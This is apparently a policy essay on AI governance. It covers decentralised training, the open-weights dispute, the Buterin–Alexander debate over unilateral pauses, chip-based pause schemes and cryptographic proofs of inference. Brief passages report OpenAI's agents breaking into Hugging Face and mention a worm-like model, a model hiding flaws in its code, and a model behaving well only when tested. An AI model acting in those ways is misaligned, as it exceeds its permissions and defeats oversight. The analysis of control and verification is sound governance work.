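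### What decentralised training means for compute governance

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two developments that could make large training runs harder for governments to monitor. Large companies might spread one run across several of their own sites, and communities might train models over the internet with nobody in overall control.

Large companies could split training across sites on a huge scale, but they would be easy to detect. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run divided among a dozen sites. The sites would use an average of over 800 megawatts each, about as much as a large power station produces. Regulators would need to assess a company's sites together, and countries enforcing a treaty would need to share what they found.

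Community training runs are harder to monitor than frontier runs but much smaller. Epoch AI found that the computation used in community runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, community runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B fell well short of the 20-fold trend, using less than twice as much computation as the earlier Consilience run.

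Epoch AI's main doubt is about how much computing power such networks can gather, rather than whether the methods would work. It considers two precedents:

- Volunteers for Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins for medical research, once gathered enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations over 100 days. That is similar to the training of GPT-4.
- Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment. Bitcoin machines can't train AI, but the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a frontier model at the end of 2025.

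Bitcoin shows how much people will invest when a token rewards them. But Bitcoin miners don't compete with a much more efficient data centre doing the same job. Anyone who owns $30 billion of AI chips could earn money by renting them to an AI company, so a decentralised network would have to pay at least as well. Epoch AI thinks community training runs are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

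Chip-based rules should therefore remain mostly effective for the most capable models, but they will be less effective for models trained with less than some amount of computation. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that, and a network the size of Folding@home would exceed it. The Act still applies to whoever puts a model on the European market, even if it was trained across many sites, but regulators would then have less independent evidence of how much computation the training used.

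An international halt might stop the largest training runs, but as algorithms improve, smaller networks could still reach the same result a few years later. Governments would have to use that time to strengthen defences or solve alignment.

Decentralised training could also leave governments with nobody to hold responsible, but that hasn't happened yet. Covenant AI chose the text for its run and set the training schedule, which it extended when too few contributors joined. It also adjusted the method when progress stalled. Contributors exchanged their work through storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company. Officials who wanted to stop the run would have known whom to contact. This is reassuring for supporters of compute governance, but a problem for people who hope that such networks will have no one in charge.

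### The July 2026 letter on open weights

Open weights create a more immediate problem, because a model trained in a large data centre can then run on anyone's computer. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Most well-known open models, including China's DeepSeek and Kimi, offer only the weights.

The dispute grew in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described the model's performance as close to that of leading American models. Some US officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open models. On 24 July a group led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights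 ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) counted 77 organisations that had signed it.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed letter hosted by Microsoft, compares open weights to open-source software. It points out that such software now supports most of the internet and is part of systems used by the US military. Open-source software also gave engineers a shared base of knowledge to build on.

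Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, replies that most of the reasons open-source software is safer don't carry over to open weights. Programmers who find a flaw in software can read the code, fix it and release a new version. Nobody can read billions of parameters that way, and a developer can't replace copies that people have already downloaded. Open weights do let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings without asking a company, which is useful for alignment research, although researchers could learn much of the same from models well behind the frontier.

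Mowshowitz also discusses the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models in a crisis. The bill exempts open-weight models, which are the hardest to stop because no company can shut down copies that others have downloaded. He supports the bill despite this exemption.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign the letter. In a statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo safety testing before release. Such a requirement could restrict open models more than closed ones. If a closed model fails, the company can add safeguards and monitor its customers, but if an open model fails, the company may have to keep the weights private because users could remove any safeguards it added.

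Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if many companies run their own models, and Anthropic loses customers to free alternatives. Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they keep their own best models closed, so signing committed them to very little.

### Access for defenders and attackers

Open weights help defenders who can't afford the leading companies' services or don't want to depend on them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to work out what had happened, as Sebastian Mallaby recounted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*. A hospital or a small country might need the same help and be unable to persuade an American company to provide it.

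Attackers have the same access to open models as defenders. On 20 November, Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's committee on China, published a report on Chinese open models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They warned that anyone can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also described break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial firms in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The tool was built for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses, so defenders could have used it too.

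The chairmen's most important evidence is how quickly an open model caught up with a restricted one. In September, an American AI company reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The American company was judging a competitor, but the US standards agency NIST also called Zhipu's model the most capable open model for cyber operations so far.

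Keeping a model closed therefore gave defenders about five months before attackers could use something similar. Whether that is long enough depends on the kind of attack. A software company can run a new model on its own code, fix the flaws it finds and send customers an update within weeks, although a hospital with old equipment may take years to install it. Five months would make little difference in biology, where Amodei fears that an AI could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons, while a defence would take several years to produce and distribute even in the best case.

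Open models carry different risks, which is a strong argument against applying one rule to all of them. A model that is good at finding software bugs and poor at biology could do more good than harm if defenders get it first. If a model can help an amateur make a pandemic virus, the benefits of open access would have to be extraordinary to justify releasing it. Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can delay releasing the weights but can never take them back.

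Open weights also make loss of control harder to prevent, because nobody can switch off every copy, as with the prototype worm Clark described. Current open models probably can't take over the world, but releasing the weights of a misaligned superintelligence would be much more dangerous.

### Who depends on whom

The other main argument for open weights is political. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, has doubts about open weights, but he writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that if AI becomes central to the economy, open weights could make the difference between "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs." People who run their own models don't have to accept a company's prices or its decisions about what they may do.

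The chairmen in the House investigation found that American companies chose Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used these models for tasks such as customer assistance and programming.

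The chairmen fear that American companies are swapping one dependence for another. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model could be harder to remove than that equipment, because developers can modify it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

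The comparison is weaker for companies that run a model on their own computers. They can keep using it if relations with China break down and can stop it from sending data abroad. But they can't easily rule out hidden flaws or biases, which the chairmen warn ordinary tests may miss. They also depend on someone to provide the next version. Some Chinese developers already require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and China's government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

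The chairmen's first set of recommendations is to build an American alternative, and they also want better tracking of which models companies use. They don't propose abandoning open weights. An American open model would reduce dependence on China, but attackers could remove its safeguards just as easily. The report treats open weights mainly as a question of which country leads, so its remedies do little about the dangers of any open model.

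### Buterin's defence of open-weight laboratories

Eight days after the House report, Buterin took nearly the opposite side in *Contra Scott on SURA*, expressing sympathy for "open-weights labs in China and elsewhere". His main disagreement is with Alexander's Plan C, in which safety-minded companies would gain a lead and then pause. He thinks open-weight developers limit how much power such a lead could give anyone.

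Vitalik Buterin argued that concentrated control of AI would leave whole countries reliant on a few firms, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). American AI companies have suggested sharing the wealth from AI, but their plans focus on their own country's population and give nobody abroad an enforceable claim. A country can depend more on a capable model it runs itself than on those companies' promises. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds that he thought open weights could spread defensive tools more widely and objected to judging all open-weight developers under one label.

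Buterin particularly dislikes the label "distillation attackers", and wrote that he had "a hard time taking seriously" the term as an insult. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Lawfare quotes Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, accusing Moonshot of secretly doing this on a large scale with American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The House chairmen say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the answers.

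He has a point about fairness, since AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Using fraudulent accounts is harder to excuse. But whether distillation is fair has little to do with whether it makes AI safer. If it lets rivals catch up cheaply, it weakens any one company's hold on AI, as Buterin wants, but it also leaves the leading company less time to pause and work on safety before others catch up. Whether people welcome this will depend on whether they mainly fear a monopoly or losing control of AI.

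Buterin also doesn't simply support releasing everything. In the new essay, he considers how he would approach safety if he were more worried about open weights. One of his suggestions is a "transparent sandbox", in which developers would physically divide a model's weights among several countries so that no single organisation held them all.

Splitting a model's weights among countries would avoid the worst feature of an open release, because the countries could stop running the model if it proved dangerous. No company or government would have sole control. Pluralis has shown that machines can train a model while each holds only one part of it, though its model was far smaller than frontier models and its participants did not have a government's resources. Countries would still have to stop one another from copying the parts they lack, and agree on who may use the model and when to switch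 it off.

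## Who should decide when frontier development stops?

Most frontier models are each owned by a single company, and no outsider has clear authority to halt their development. In November 2026, Buterin and Scott Alexander argued publicly about how to respond. Both prefer a slowdown that covers everybody, but they disagree about what safety-minded companies and their staff should do if the rest of the world refuses.

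### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In a LessWrong post, *Against SURA*, Alexander coined the term SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for a position he thinks is a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition. Under this definition, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if its rivals carry on. Its employees must quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company is better than its competitors. A country that takes the danger seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects other countries to keep racing. Alexander objects that supporters of SURA have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

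His first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause. He thinks it probably won't happen, and that Plan C, his name for everything else, accounts for a large share of the futures in which people survive. In the version of Plan C he hopes for, safety-minded companies build up a lead over less careful ones. When AI is about to become truly dangerous, they pause together and use the lead to work on alignment, then release an aligned AI just before the others catch up.

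Plan A, a global pause, needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology to verify that everyone has stopped. Plan C needs leading companies to have many staff who care about alignment, and SURA would remove those people. Alexander therefore wants to campaign for Plan A while keeping Plan C viable.

The argument depends on how likely people are to survive under Plan C, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give people a 90% chance of survival, while Plan C would otherwise give them 40%. Their overall chance is 45%. If SURA raised the chance of a pause to 15%, it would be worthwhile only if it lowered survival under Plan C by less than about three percentage points. But if Plan C gave people just a 5% chance, SURA would break even after reducing that chance to zero. People therefore have much more reason to protect Plan C if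 they think alignment in a race is merely difficult than if they think it is nearly hopeless.

### Objections from AI safety researchers and writers

Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause is best and that people should prepare for it to fail, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that SURA harms the fallback plan much. Extreme versions might, but he expects reasonable ones to improve the odds of both plans. He also denies that every individual has to follow the strategy that would be best for the world, so some people can work inside companies while others leave and campaign.

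Mowshowitz thinks people who quit leading companies and raise the alarm clearly get results. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, is a good example. But his departure did not slow OpenAI down, and the company lost an employee who might have objected from inside.

Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacked a weak version of the case for a unilateral pause. Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposes that one leading company stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on improving capabilities. The company would move staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if no other company followed.

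A company could pause quickly because it would define the pause to suit its own teams, and could tighten the definition later with other companies and governments. If it resumed after two months, it would lose only about two months of its lead. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run shows that a company can accept a delay of this size.

Alexander might answer that a company should promise to pause if the others do, since it gives up nothing if they refuse. Irving thinks such promises are harder to obtain than they look. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence, such as when a rival says it has slowed down but keeps buying chips. Companies rarely make large decisions on such evidence, so an actual pause may be easier to arrange than a promise of a conditional one.

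### Buterin's reply

Buterin replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA*, saying he had only "medium confidence" in his views. He calls Alexander one of his top five heroes, and he builds his case on Alexander's older essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*. It divides methods of winning an argument into symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for anyone, and asymmetric weapons, which work better for people who are right. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least in good conditions, because the side with the truth has better evidence.

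Buterin thinks Plan C is a symmetric weapon because any company can decide that it is the responsible one and should therefore go faster. He finds Alexander's version much more thoughtful than the openly nationalist argument that America must win the race, but he sees little practical difference between them, because in both, people who trust themselves speed up so that people they don't trust don't get there first.

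According to EconoTimes, Buterin expects that if several companies adopt the plan, each will see a rival's faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, even though all of them say they are protecting the public. He also expects a company trying to keep its lead to become more secretive and trust fewer people. He describes this as a shift from a "large-coalition" to a "small-coalition" way of thinking, which could leave decisions about AI to a few executives, advisers and officials.

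The industry's history gives him some support. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they did not want Google to control advanced AI, and former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic to put more emphasis on safety. Each company added a competitor to the race. But relations between OpenAI and Anthropic have not broken down completely, since Pachocki and Amodei both signed the July letter.

Buterin also questions three technical assumptions that Plan C depends on: that somebody can align a superintelligence, that developers can improve its safety separately from its abilities, and that the leading company can stay in control under the pressure of a race. The second matters because a pause is supposed to be for safety work alone. If the same research makes the AI both safer and more capable, as Nielsen says human feedback did, a company could continue the race while claiming to have paused.

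His moral test is whether the world would be better if everyone behaved the same way. SURA passes because the race would end if everyone followed it. If only worried people follow it, the race continues without them, as Alexander fears. The test is therefore more useful for choosing a society's rules than for deciding what one worried employee should do when others will not follow them.

Buterin presents quitting and speaking out (SURA) as one option for such employees. He suggests that others might work purely on socially beneficial uses of AI or leave the field quietly. This is milder than the position Alexander described, which made quitting obligatory and also applied to companies and countries.

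### Alexander's answer

Alexander replied that he supports bargains in which everyone gains. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of the reply. Alexander repeats that his first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If those companies fail to agree, which he accepts is possible, he does not think people should press the better side to "unilaterally surrender".

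He compares this to asking Ukraine's soldiers to desert because war is evil, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He also supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, though he thinks both parties lie constantly, and he stays on Twitter so that bad people don't dominate it.

Pace, who helps run LessWrong, thinks these comparisons leave out the danger that a company poses to everybody, including itself. In one of his alternatives, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow Mexico's government, and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had defeated the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it. In another, two social media platforms are addictive enough to kill their users, and the owners of one promise to fix it once everybody has joined.

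Pace's examples are closer to the problem, because Ukraine's weapons don't threaten to destroy Ukraine whenever its soldiers use them. But the examples apply only if good intentions hardly reduce the danger, which Alexander disputes. Suppose a careful company has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 60% chance. If the careful company finishes first and its AI prevents the careless one from finishing, racing cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. If the careless company carries on anyway, the total risk rises to 68%. Alexander therefore has to show that finishing first would protect people from whoever finishes second.

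In Buterin's summary of Plan C, the leading companies can't stop the others and can only release an aligned AI before the others catch up. A later EconoTimes article describes a more forceful plan, in which one company halts its rivals around the world. That would deal with a careless company, but it would also give one company the kind of power over everyone else that Buterin fears most.

### Making people pay for damage

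Buterin had set out his own alternatives in his January 2025 essay on d/acc, beginning with legal liability, which would let people harmed by an AI sue. He preferred liability to rules about particular kinds of model because those rules go out of date. California's SB-1047 bill, for example, applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt. DeepSeek then trained a model of leading quality for about $6 million, and developers of newer models were shifting their spending from training to computing each answer.

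He considered four groups who might have to pay:

- **Users** decide what an AI does, so he thought liability gave them the best incentives. They would want tools that keep checking what the user intends, and would avoid agents that might run off and act alone.
- **Deployers** offer AI as a service. They usually have more money than users and can refuse dangerous requests.
- **Developers** build the model and can make it safer from the start.
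- **Owners of hijacked equipment** would be liable if an AI took over their machines in the course of a catastrophic attack. Buterin thought this idea deserved more attention because it would push the whole world to improve its security.

Holding users liable may not work when they are anonymous or too poor to pay damages. Buterin replied that most of a developer's customers are neither, and that they would demand products that didn't expose them to lawsuits. He still thought somebody with money should be liable. Deployer and developer liability work badly for open models, but he expected the most powerful models to be closed. Kimi K3's performance makes that expectation less likely to hold.

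Holding owners liable for attacks made with their hijacked equipment would sometimes punish victims. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had used its computers to attack a power grid, Hugging Face might have had to pay for the damage. A large company can improve its security or buy insurance, but a small hospital may be able to do neither. Courts could limit the rule to owners who neglected ordinary precautions.

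Liability works poorly for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it has, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $1 billion, so liability gives it reason to consider only a hundredth of the expected damage. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, which would make companies pay for some of this risk in advance. Courts would then have to estimate how close a company had come to a catastrophe.

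Militaries are the biggest gap in legal liability as a check on AI development. Governments seldom let people sue their armed forces, and Buterin thought a military was the most likely source of a disastrous superintelligence. He therefore looked for a rule, enforced through hardware, that would bind governments too.

### A worldwide soft pause

If liability was not enough, Buterin wanted a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. The delay is short, but he thought a year of work in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. It is surprising to find a leading advocate of decentralisation proposing a global off-switch. Buterin described how cryptography could make one harder to misuse:

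1. Manufacturers add a secure chip to all industrial AI hardware. Consumer devices do not get one.
2. The chip lets the hardware run for a week at a time.
3. Three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each sign a permission for the next week. The hardware needs all three signatures.
4. Every machine in the world uses the same signatures. The chip could also demand a zero-knowledge proof that the bodies had published them on a blockchain.
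5. If any signature is missing, all the industrial hardware stops.

The permission in the fourth step doesn't name a machine, so once the bodies publish it, anyone can use it. They therefore can't allow an army to continue while stopping a university. Ordinary laws can include exemptions, and Buterin expected governments to demand them for their armed forces. He thought random inspections could check that manufacturers had installed the chips.

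The bodies' power would also be limited to stopping the machines. They could not run them, read their data or decide who owned them. The DAO curators he discussed in 2016 were similarly limited. This limit makes the off-switch easier to reconcile with the rest of his politics, because he has objected mainly to powers that a few people can use for their own purposes, rather than to all central power.

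Requiring three signatures lets any one body force a shutdown by withholding its own. If each body had an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly withholding its signature, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in a year would be 14%. Requiring only two signatures would reduce that risk to below 1%, but a body that recognised a real emergency could no longer force a shutdown alone. A body could also threaten to withhold its signature until governments met an unrelated demand. Hospitals and banks that rely on AI would be under pressure to give in.

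The scheme also has to be in place long before anyone needs it. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and every new industrial chip includes the secure chip. Chips that include it would make up half the stock after one year, 90% after more than three years and 99% after nearly seven. Christiano fears a takeover within three years. Governments that needed the scheme sooner would have to remove older hardware or add locks to it, which is more expensive and much less popular than regulating new chips.

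A tenfold cut would also lose some of its effect during the pause. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for the same result each year, the remaining hardware could do four times as much after two years, or 40% of what all the hardware could do before the cut. After a hundredfold cut, it could do 4%. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly than this because researchers need computing power to test new ones, but the difference suggests that Buterin's upper figure is much safer than his lower one.

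He excluded consumer hardware to avoid putting spy chips in laptops. He expected the annoyance of connecting to the internet every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme. But decentralised training makes the exemption more important than it was in 2025, since Pluralis has already trained a model mostly on consumer graphics cards. A network would have to grow enormously to replace the missing data centres, but if one did, governments might try to regulate home computers.

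The pause would also take computers away from defenders. Buterin wants people to use the time to secure software and prepare for pandemics, but AI now does much of the work of finding bugs. Exempting defensive projects would help them, but it would break the all-or-nothing rule and give everyone else a reason to ask for an exemption. Defenders could prepare by getting smaller tools to run on ordinary computers before the pause.

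The most common doubt is whether governments would agree. According to Coinlive, one critic called the proposal naive without military enforcement, and was sure such enforcement would not happen. Buterin replied that it was "a daunting task", but that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. That comparison is fair, but he didn't say in that reply what would happen if a country made its own chips without the lock. A treaty would probably need some penalty for that.

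### How it compares with mainstream compute governance

Mainstream researchers have proposed a much longer pause that also relies on chips. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an October report by a Berkeley working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The group concludes that a pause could last at least ten years if world leaders wanted one and needed only to know that others were complying.

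Under their plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These would run approved models quickly but be of little practical use for training new ones, even if stolen. Governments would gradually remove most or all of the older chips.

| | Buterin's soft pause | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | 90–99% of the world's computing power | Production of chips that can train frontier models, then use of most existing ones |
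| How long | 1–2 years | At least 10 years |
| What still works | Consumer devices | Approved models on inference-only chips |
| Who decides | Three international bodies, every week | Governments, through an agreement |

The group is confident partly because the chip supply chain is concentrated, and a cheat would find it extremely hard to bypass. Training a model that clearly advanced the frontier would also take a large fraction of the world's computing power for months or years. The group makes an exception for an unexpected breakthrough in training methods, and that exception could become important over a decade.

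A hardwired pause would be much less disruptive than a soft pause, because people could keep using the AI they already had. But somebody would have to approve the models that chips could run. A government with that job could keep out a competitor, or a model that answered questions the government disliked. The soft pause gives nobody this power, since it turns everything off together. Builders of decentralised AI would probably find a two-year shutdown easier to accept than ten years of chips that run only officially approved models.

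The soft pause is also easier to end. The three bodies need only sign again, whereas governments leaving a hardwired pause would have to rebuild the supply of training chips, which makes that pause harder to break but also harder to correct. Katja Grace, who led the 2022 survey of researchers that Buterin cited in his first d/acc essay, thinks people worry too much about getting stuck in a pause. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares them to someone on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as useful as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it. Her argument is weaker if the officials who approve models come to depend on the rules staying in place.

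Both plans differ from export controls, which stop other countries from buying chips. Buterin objects that such controls mean trusting one's own side and nobody else. He thought it risky for the US to race to a decisive advantage and then force China to accept limits, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had advocated. Amodei's plan to slow American companies while holding China back has some of the same problem. Buterin's 2026 objection to Plan C resembles his objection to Aschenbrenner's proposal, since in both cases one group gets ahead and then decides for the rest.

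### Splitting a model between countries

Buterin's "transparent sandbox" would divide a model's weights among several countries, letting them control that model without stopping all the others. One way is to give each country a stage of the model, as Pluralis does with its participants' machines. Answering a user's question would require every country to run its stage in turn for each word fragment, so any country could stop the model by switching off its own stage.

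This would be slower than using one data centre. If three countries took turns and each transfer took 50 milliseconds, a user would get at most six or seven word fragments a second. The countries could serve many users at once, so this speed might be acceptable for scientific research, but it would be less suitable for an agent that needs thousands of steps.

The countries would also have to train the model in pieces, or else make sure that whoever trained it kept no complete copy. Even then, a country could secretly use distillation to make a copy. The countries could limit how many questions each of them asked and let all of them see the records, though users would lose some privacy.

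The sandbox also covers only the models that countries agree to put into it, so a government that wanted an AI for its own army could build one outside it. Splitting the weights would therefore work best alongside limits on chips. Countries would have a reason to accept those limits, because joining would give them access to a shared model that they could not otherwise build.

### How well have DAOs made decisions?

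Crypto communities have years of mixed experience with sharing power among large numbers of people. Before Ethereum's 2016 hard fork, holders could vote with their ether on whether to return The DAO's money. In *Notes on Blockchain Governance* (2017), Buterin put the turnout at only 4.5% of all ether, though the decision affected everyone on the network.

Voting power is also very concentrated. The research company Chainalysis looked at ten major DAOs in 2022 and found that less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. This is partly because votes are weighted by token holdings.

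Robin Fritsch, Marino Müller and Roger Wattenhofer offered a partial defence the same year, in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*. They also found that a few addresses held most of the voting power in the three Ethereum projects they studied, Compound, Uniswap and ENS. But these large voters rarely overturned the result that smaller voters wanted. They may have agreed with the smaller voters, or settled the important questions before the vote. Addresses also don't match people one to one, since an exchange can hold tokens for many customers and one investor can use many addresses.

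Low turnout is less worrying if people choose delegates to vote for them, as they can in all three projects. Most citizens don't vote on individual laws either. Delegation helps voters who lack time or expertise, but it doesn't change who has the most tokens to delegate.

A more serious problem is that attackers can exploit emergency voting rules. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a single transaction and used it to gain more than two-thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, a project that issued a stablecoin. The developers had included a rule that let a two-thirds majority act without the usual wait, so that members could respond quickly to danger. The attacker used it to approve a proposal to hand over the project's funds, then repaid the loan and left Beanstalk with losses of about $182 million.

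MakerDAO, the lending system whose tokens an anonymous supporter gave to MIRI, designed its emergency shutdown differently. When the system launched in 2019, holders of 50,000 MKR, about 5% of the supply, could shut it down without a majority vote by permanently giving up those tokens. A minority could therefore stop a disaster that the majority had missed, but a false alarm was very expensive. The signers in Buterin's soft pause would face no such penalty, but a treaty could add one. For example, a body that caused a shutdown could lose its seat unless an independent review later supported the decision.

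Buterin's own theory suggests why he does not propose a token vote on whether to pause AI. In *DAOs are not corporations* (2022), he distinguished decisions where a compromise is better than either extreme from those where it is worse. Large groups are good at the first kind, such as dividing a budget, but can produce poor compromises on the second, such as how to respond to a pandemic. A pause is mostly the second kind, because if only half the developers stopped, the world could lose much of the benefit of AI and still face the danger.

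Crypto communities can also split when some members think a decision is bad, a remedy that AI developers would lack. People who rejected Ethereum's fork could carry on with the old ledger. But if a company rejected a pause and kept training, any superintelligence it built could endanger everyone who had agreed to stop.

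## Can cryptography and blockchains help oversee AI?

Buterin's soft pause and shared sandbox both need a way to check what other people's computers are doing. Cryptographers can already prove which model wrote an answer, and secure chips can report which program they ran, but neither shows whether the model is aligned. Both also rely on secure cryptography, and in late 2026 AI companies found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods now in use.

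### Proving which model answered

A customer who sends a question to an AI company gets back text and nothing else. The company could use a cheaper model than it advertised or cut the answer short, and the customer might never know. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a proof system that would expose this:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short string that would be different if anyone changed a single weight.
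2. The server answers with a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models round decimals differently on different chips, so two honest runs can produce different text.
3. The server creates a proof that these weights, this question and a random seed that the customer helped to choose lead to exactly this answer.
4. The customer checks the proof without needing the weights.

The server turns the model's calculation into equations between polynomials, and the checker tests the equations at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points, so if the checker picks from about 2¹²⁴ points, a false equation will almost certainly fail. Allowing for every part of the system, Solberg puts the chance of error in each round of the proof at about one in 10³¹.

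Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the model's weights. Someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the whole model, which makes Sable suitable only for open-weight models. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, hides the weights and has handled the largest model so far, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

| System | Largest model proved | Cost of a proof | Hides the weights? |
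|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 41–50 times the work of answering; 6.4 cents for 4,096 word fragments | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion, of which each word fragment uses 16.15 billion | 70–95 times the work of answering | Yes |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the figure for zkLLM, and Pogorelec (2026) gives the one for FlashProve's extra work in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The work needed to produce proofs has fallen quickly, but a company that proved every answer would still need dozens of times as much computing power.

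FlashProve's proofs also cover less than Sable's. By default, each proof checks a single word fragment, and a reply the server cut short still passes as a shorter reply. Sable checks the whole reply, including whether it stopped in the right place.

Both systems prove the output of a simplified model, so the company has to serve that model to its customers. In one test, Sable's version and the original agreed on the most likely next word fragment only 86.3% of the time. For two other models, Sable's versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard exams. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove answers from models as companies normally run them, including any hidden instructions, but a proof for a model with just 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds.

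### What the proofs leave out

A proof of this kind does not show whether a model is aligned. If a misaligned model hides a flaw in a program it writes, the server can still produce a valid proof that the model wrote the program.

Proofs can still make safety tests more useful. An evaluator can publish the model's commitment next to its test results, so that customers can confirm their answers come from the model that passed. This would partly address Qiao Wang's suspicion that OpenAI gave customers a weakened model, but it could not show that OpenAI had no better model in reserve. It also would not help with a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because the company would be deploying the same model that the evaluator tested.

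Secure hardware is much cheaper. A protected part of the chip records what software the machine loads and signs the record with a key the manufacturer built in. Anyone who relies on the record has to trust that the manufacturer kept its keys safe and that nobody has tampered with the chip. A cloud company's customer may accept this, but a government inspecting a rival's data centre has less reason to, because the rival owns the chips and can spend heavily on attacking them.

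### Auditing companies and checking treaties

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests using proofs to catch a routing service that secretly swaps in another model or an attacker who alters the replies. It adds that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

The company could commit to all its answers, and the auditor could then choose only some for it to prove. If proving an answer takes 50 times as much computing as producing it, proving one in a thousand adds 5% to the company's computing. An auditor who checked 300 answers at random would have a 95% chance of catching a company that used the wrong model for 1% of its answers.

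*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a lighter method. The server commits to all the intermediate values in its calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, and then reveals only those along one path through the network. This is fast enough for everyday use, but a small change outside that path could go undetected, and the check reveals some of the model's weights.

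Treaties are harder to check, because inspectors mostly want to know what a data centre did *not* do. Its operator could prove that some chips answered questions with an approved model, while secretly using others to train a forbidden one. Cryptography could make a hardware pause easier to check, but inspectors would still need to count the site's chips and compare their capacity with the work the operator had proved. At a site with 10,000 chips, proofs covering 90% of capacity would leave the equivalent of 1,000 chips unexplained.

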